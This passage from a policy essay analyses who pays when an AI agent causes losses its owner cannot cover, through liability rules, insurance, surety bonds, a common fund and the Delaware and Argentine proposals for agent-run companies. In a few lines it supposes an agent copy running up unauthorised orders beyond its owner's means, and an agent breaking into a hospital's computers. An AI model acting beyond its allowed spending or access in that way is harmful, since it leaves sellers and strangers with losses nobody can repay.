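A fault-based rule, under which the company pays only if it skipped the precaution, would lower this figure. Taking the precaution would then remove the company's whole liability instead of halving it. That would make the precaution worth 2% of the company's assets, so assets of $250,000 would be enough. Shavell likewise finds that owners with few assets have a stronger incentive to take care under fault-based liability than under strict liability. The import company's assets fall far short under either rule.

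A company may also use an agent that nobody should use. If the agent saves $10,000 a year in staff time and the company's own expected loss is $1,200, the agent looks like a bargain to the company. But the total expected loss is $18,000, and even with the precaution, the agent would cost $14,000 a year, more than it saves.

The company has even less reason to limit the size of a loss. A spending limit of $48,000, enforced across all its agents and copies, would cut the expected loss from $18,000 to $960 a year. The company would gain only $240 of that $17,040 reduction, because a $60,000 loss would ruin it as completely as a $900,000 loss. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies accidents in which people control the size of the harm but not its probability. It finds that banning judgment-proof people from the activity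 altogether could be best.

These figures leave out some of what a real business has to lose. A company that went bankrupt would lose its customers and future profits, and its director might have to repay a bank loan they had personally guaranteed. Someone who set up a company just to run one agent would lose none of that.

### Insurance that rewards care

Insurance can make the company take the full $900,000 loss into account when it decides whether to take the precaution. If an insurer set the premium at exactly the expected loss, the company would pay $18,000 a year without the precaution and $9,000 with it, so spending $5,000 on the precaution would cut its premium by $9,000.

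The insurer has to know whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't tell, it will charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured company will gain nothing from being careful, compared with $600 without insurance. Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

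Insurers can probably observe a good deal about agents. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers began requiring businesses to use multi-factor authentication to get cyber cover. An insurer could similarly ask for evidence that an agent's key is stored in a chip, that its credentials expire after ten minutes and that somebody counts its orders. Insurers would find it much harder to judge whether an agent's instructions are clear.

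Few companies like this one would buy the policy voluntarily, because fourteen fifteenths of the premium would pay for losses that the company could never cover itself. In Shavell's model, an owner who doesn't mind risk buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the possible loss, and a cautious owner buys it only above a certain level of assets. Compulsory insurance solves this but may keep small businesses from using agents that are worth the risk.

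Requiring insurance also doesn't ensure that everyone buys it. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, but the Insurance Research Council, which the industry funds, estimated that 15.4% of drivers had none in 2023. Drivers who comply may still have too little. California requires only $30,000 of cover for one injured person and $15,000 for property damage, while Britain requires unlimited cover for injuries and £1.2 million for property damage.

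California requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests a driverless car on public roads, using insurance, a surety bond or its own assets. The state can check this because it issues the testing permit. An AI agent needs no permit to start, so a similar rule would have to apply when the agent asks for credit, a payment token or a server.

An ordinary liability policy might not help the sellers anyway, because such policies usually cover injuries and damaged property and often exclude debts under a contract. The packaging shop could buy trade credit insurance, which pays a seller when a customer doesn't. That would protect the shop, but the import company still wouldn't take the precaution.

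### Bonds, capital and a common fund

A *surety bond* is better suited to unpaid bills. The owner pays a third party, the surety, to promise that it will cover claims up to a set sum if the owner doesn't. The surety can then demand the money back from the owner, so it checks the owner's finances closely before signing and may ask for collateral.

The United States requires bonds like this in several trades. A freight broker needs one for $75,000, so that truckers get paid if the broker fails. An American importer typically needs a bond for customs duties, so the import company may already deal with a surety. But a $75,000 bond would cover only $250 of the sellers' loss on each $3,000 order.

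*Minimum capital* rules require an owner to keep money of its own. If the minimum were $500,000, an owner would have just enough at stake to make the precaution worth paying for. The import company couldn't meet the requirement, and a richer company would have to leave the $500,000 idle. If that money could otherwise earn 5%, this would cost the company $25,000 a year, more than the expected harm.

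The last instrument is a fund that pays when nobody else can. Every company that sells motor insurance in Britain must belong to the Motor Insurers' Bureau and help fund it. Insurers set up the bureau in 1946 to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, and it later began to compensate victims of untraced drivers too. It gets more than 25,000 claims a year.

A fund for agents could work the same way. Suppose 100,000 owners contribute and 20 incidents a year each leave $840,000 unpaid. The fund would need $16.8 million a year, or $168 from each owner. That is modest, but charging every owner the same amount wouldn't reward the careful ones.

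Sellers might also stop checking agents if the fund paid every bill. To prevent this sort of problem, the British bureau generally refuses claims from passengers who knew that the driver was uninsured, and it pays for property damaged by an untraced driver only if the crash also caused a serious injury. A fund for agents could refuse claims from sellers that shipped on credit without checking a grant, but pay hospitals in full for attacks by agents.

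Charging only registered owners would be a mistake, because they would pay for losses that unregistered agents caused, and some would leave the register to avoid the bill. Britain collects the money from insurers. For AI agents, the natural equivalent would be hosts and payment firms, since unregistered agents use them too.

| Instrument | What the import company provides | What the sellers can collect from it | Does the company take the $5,000 precaution? |
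| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance for $900,000 | $18,000 a year, or $9,000 with the precaution | $900,000 | Yes, if the insurer checks |
| Bond for $75,000 | A yearly fee, about $2,250 at 3% | $75,000 | Only if the surety insists |
| Minimum capital of $500,000 | More than it has, so it can't use the agent | Up to $500,000 from an owner that qualifies | A qualifying owner would |
| Common fund with equal contributions | $168 a year | Up to the $840,000 the company can't pay | No |

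Limiting what a purchasing agent can owe would be cheaper than insuring $900,000. The company could buy a $48,000 bond, at perhaps $1,440 a year, and sellers would ship on credit only while the agent's unpaid orders totaled less than $48,000. The bond would then cover every order. Sellers would have to check a shared count of the agent's spending before each shipment, and several payment schemes are still developing such a count.

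A spending limit doesn't help when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Compulsory insurance backed by a fund looks like the best arrangement for harm to strangers, provided insurers are willing to sell the policies.

### What insurers were selling in 2026

At the start of 2026, many insurers were trying to reduce their cover for AI. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader clause for several kinds of professional and management liability policy, excluding claims from any actual or alleged use of AI. A business could therefore discover after an incident that its liability policy doesn't cover the agent.

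Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's market in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, tests agents against its own standard before it arranges insurance. Shavell's argument requires this kind of observation. These products mostly suit companies that build or deploy AI at some scale, and it isn't clear that a business with $60,000 could buy one at a reasonable price.

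The lack of insurance also affects what the law can require of deployers. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents if deployers had no practical way to manage the risk, such as insurance.

Insurers worry particularly about one fault causing thousands of claims. Car crashes are mostly independent, so a company that insures 10,000 drivers can predict its yearly bill quite well. But agents that share a model can fail for the same reason on the same day. An open-source agent now called OpenClaw suggests how fast one program can spread. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that it can read a user's email and run commands on the user's computer, and that it had more than 260,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026.

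Suppose an insurer has *n* policies, each with a probability *p* of a claim in a given year, and the correlation between any two policies is *r*. The number of claims has a standard deviation of

√(*n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)).

With 10,000 policies and a 2% chance of a claim on each, the insurer expects 200 claims a year. If the policies are independent, the standard deviation is 14. A correlation of only 0.01 between policies raises it to about 141, so a year with 400 claims is no longer very unlikely. In the extreme case, all 10,000 agents fail together once in 50 years. Claims still average $180 million a year, but the insurer would owe $9 billion at once, which is 50 years of premiums if premiums only cover expected claims.

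A register could help here if it recorded which models each agent uses, as Hadfield and colleagues propose. An insurer could then count how many of its policies depend on the same model and stop selling new ones when there were too many. The register still wouldn't show hidden connections between agents, such as a shared software library.

American nuclear plant owners share the losses from a large accident. The law requires $500 million of insurance for each large plant, and if damages exceed that, every reactor's owner has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This works because the contributors are mostly large utilities. Ten thousand small companies whose agents had just failed at the same time couldn't cover one another's losses, so the extra money would have to come from model developers, large hosts or the state.

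Copies also make the payout depend on how a policy's wording groups claims. Suppose a policy makes the import company pay the first $5,000 of each claim. The insurer pays $895,000 if it counts the copy's 300 orders of $3,000 each as one claim, but nothing if it counts each order separately. An agent's policy should therefore treat everything an agent and its copies do because of the same fault as one claim, and should cover instances the owner didn't know about.

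### Werbach's reward for registering

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) combines a register with a source of money. He argues that tort, contract and agency law can't hold agents accountable unless somebody can identify who is responsible, trace causes, establish authority and, where an agent handles money or poses a serious risk, find funds to pay claims. He proposes a three-tier blockchain register, drawing on how businesses and securities got identifying numbers.

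*Basic registration* gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. *Standard registration* creates a new kind of legal object with defined attributes, much as incorporation creates a company, and gives legal protections in return. *Full registration* requires a surety bond and a way to settle disputes.

The owner would post the bond through a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that pays out when preset conditions are met. It can check whether money has moved between wallets but not whether the boxes arrived. Somebody has to decide disputed claims, and Werbach wants to handle this with a *Ricardian contract*, which people can read as a legal document and software can process as data.

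Werbach would keep registration voluntary and attract owners mainly by offering limited liability, similar to the protection that usually means owners of an ordinary company lose only what they put into it. As a safeguard, courts could still use *veil-piercing*, which means disregarding the separate entity and making the people behind it pay. He expects the register to give insurers the information they need for an insurance market to develop, so that the system can sustain itself without a government mandate.

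This gives owners a better reason to register than an appeal to good behaviour. But limited liability has to require a bond. If owners could get it at the standard tier, they would have little reason to buy a bond at the full tier. A small bond could also leave victims worse off than having no register. If the import company could lose only a $10,000 bond instead of its $60,000, the $5,000 precaution would be worth $100 a year to it.

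The system also depends partly on governments. A private register's terms don't bind outsiders, so the protection can't limit outsiders' claims unless a legislature or court recognises it.

Veil-piercing is expensive for a creditor to rely on, and the packaging shop wouldn't start such a case over $3,000. A 1991 study by Robert Thompson, an American law professor, found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of some 1,600 reported cases, but those were mostly disputes that somebody had thought worth litigating.

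### Companies run by agents

*Legal personhood* is the ability to have legal rights and duties. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Hadfield and colleagues say a legislature could choose which of these rights and duties to give agents. For example, it could require agents to pay taxes and obey safety laws without giving them every right that a human has. The Delaware and Argentine proposals would give legal personhood to companies that agents run.

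Delaware's version is the *artificial intelligence company*, or AIC, proposed in a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The member could be a person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. Only Delaware organisations could apply during the trial period.

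The draft has unusually detailed rules about money. An AIC has to be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. It must also satisfy

assets > liabilities + *M* and cash ≥ *M*,

where *M* is a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets. The draft gives no figure. The member has to put in enough cash at the start and add more when necessary, and may not take money out if this would break the rule. Creditors can enforce the duty to contribute.

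Suppose the import company is based in Delaware and moves its purchasing agent into an AIC with $30,000, and *M* is $20,000. The AIC can then owe up to $10,000. The copy's fourth order would bring the AIC's debts to $12,000, breaking the rule within four minutes.

The draft is less clear about what happens next. Read literally, it would make the import company contribute more money as the debts grew, until it had contributed enough to cover all $900,000. The sellers could demand that money, and the company's other $30,000 would go to them too. But another clause makes the AIC responsible for its own debts and protects the member from paying them "by way of contribution or otherwise" just because it is the member. If a court gave priority to that clause, the sellers would get about three cents on the dollar instead of nearly seven. Legislators should settle which clause has priority before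 they vote, because that decides how much the shield protects the member.

The member can also be liable for fraud, for a wilful violation of the law, and for business outside the AIC's stated purpose that it knew or should have known about. If the AIC had too little capital when it acted, creditors can argue that it was merely the member's instrument or agent.

The AIC would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. Each AIC would have to tell the businesses it deals with that it is part of a test and explain how to complain (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, and AICs couldn't run banks. According to Spotlight Delaware, legislators are likely to take up the bill in 2027.

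Argentina's government sent its bill to the Senate in May 2026, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports. The draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would let any type of company become an "automated company" if it operates through algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary business. The company would have to put the word "Automatizada" in its name.

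| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's automated company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it | One member, which can't be another AIC | One or more members; a company with a single owner can own another such company |
| What capital it needs | Enough for its business, plus a minimum that the Secretary of State sets | The article on automated companies adds no special amount |
| Who pays for harm by its agents | The AIC, and in some cases the member | The company, from its own assets |
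| When owners lose protection | Fraud, wilful violations, business outside the stated purpose; possibly too little capital | When someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent |
| Status | Draft; legislators likely to consider it in 2027 | Still a bill in late September 2026 |

The Argentine bill also has a more autonomous form, which could operate with no shareholders. It is modelled on a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, whose rules and records are on a blockchain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, points out that this form would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That liability may not cover a runaway purchase two years later.

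Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Another bill before Argentina's lower house (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies but would add rules on identifying their real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for outsiders.

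### An extra defendant or an extra shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that an AIC gives victims a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. They think a ban would fail, and that agents' business would move offshore or to anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach if it had no lawful home. Hadfield and colleagues add that other businesses may hesitate to deal with an agent they can't sue.

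The draft does make an AIC easy to sue. The AIC must have a registered office in Delaware and a registered agent (someone who receives court papers) with a staffed office. The public record names the member, and the AI manager must keep a signed record of everything it does. The law would presume that the manager intended any consequence a careful person would have foreseen, so a victim wouldn't have to argue about what software can intend. An AIC that loses its member must close, so it can't become an ownerless agent.

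John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join. The import company is already liable for its purchasing agent under the default rules for owners. If it moves the agent into an AIC, the sellers can sue the AIC, which has $30,000, but may no longer be able to sue the import company, which has the rest of the money.

The danger is greater with a rich owner. A company with $1 billion would pay for the $5,000 precaution because its expected loss would fall by $9,000 a year. If the law let it move the agent into a separate company with $50,000 and lose no more than that, the saving would fall to $500 and it would drop the precaution. Companies can already do some of this with ordinary subsidiaries. Delaware's duty to add capital could prevent it if courts enforced the duty strictly. Argentina's rule that one single-owner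 company can own another makes it easier to put several companies with little money between an agent and its owner's assets.

The people promoting the Delaware plan also have something to gain. Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of the company building it. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, and the Secretary of State has said that a new kind of company would help the state's finances. Fees can make a registrar less interested in asking hard questions, as has happened with ship registers.

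Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks whether agents would cause less harm if they owned assets, either because they feared losing money or wanted to accumulate more. This is speculative. A model may act to protect its balance in one task and ignore it in the next, so capital rules should assume that only the owner responds to incentives.

Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary, because existing law on liability, property and companies can hold people accountable for what agents do. That seems right for any agent with an owner who can pay. An agent with no owner would be the strongest case for a new legal entity, but Delaware's draft requires the entity to have a member, and whoever runs an anonymous agent is unlikely to volunteer to be one.

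A register that accepts these companies should list the member next to the AIC, along with the AIC's current capital and any bond or insurance. It should let the AIC replace the member as owner of record only if the capital, bond and insurance together cover the most its agents can owe. For the import company's purchasing agent with the $48,000 limit, the AIC would need $48,000 in cover. Without an enforced limit it would need at least $900,000, and the company might as well keep the agent in its own name.
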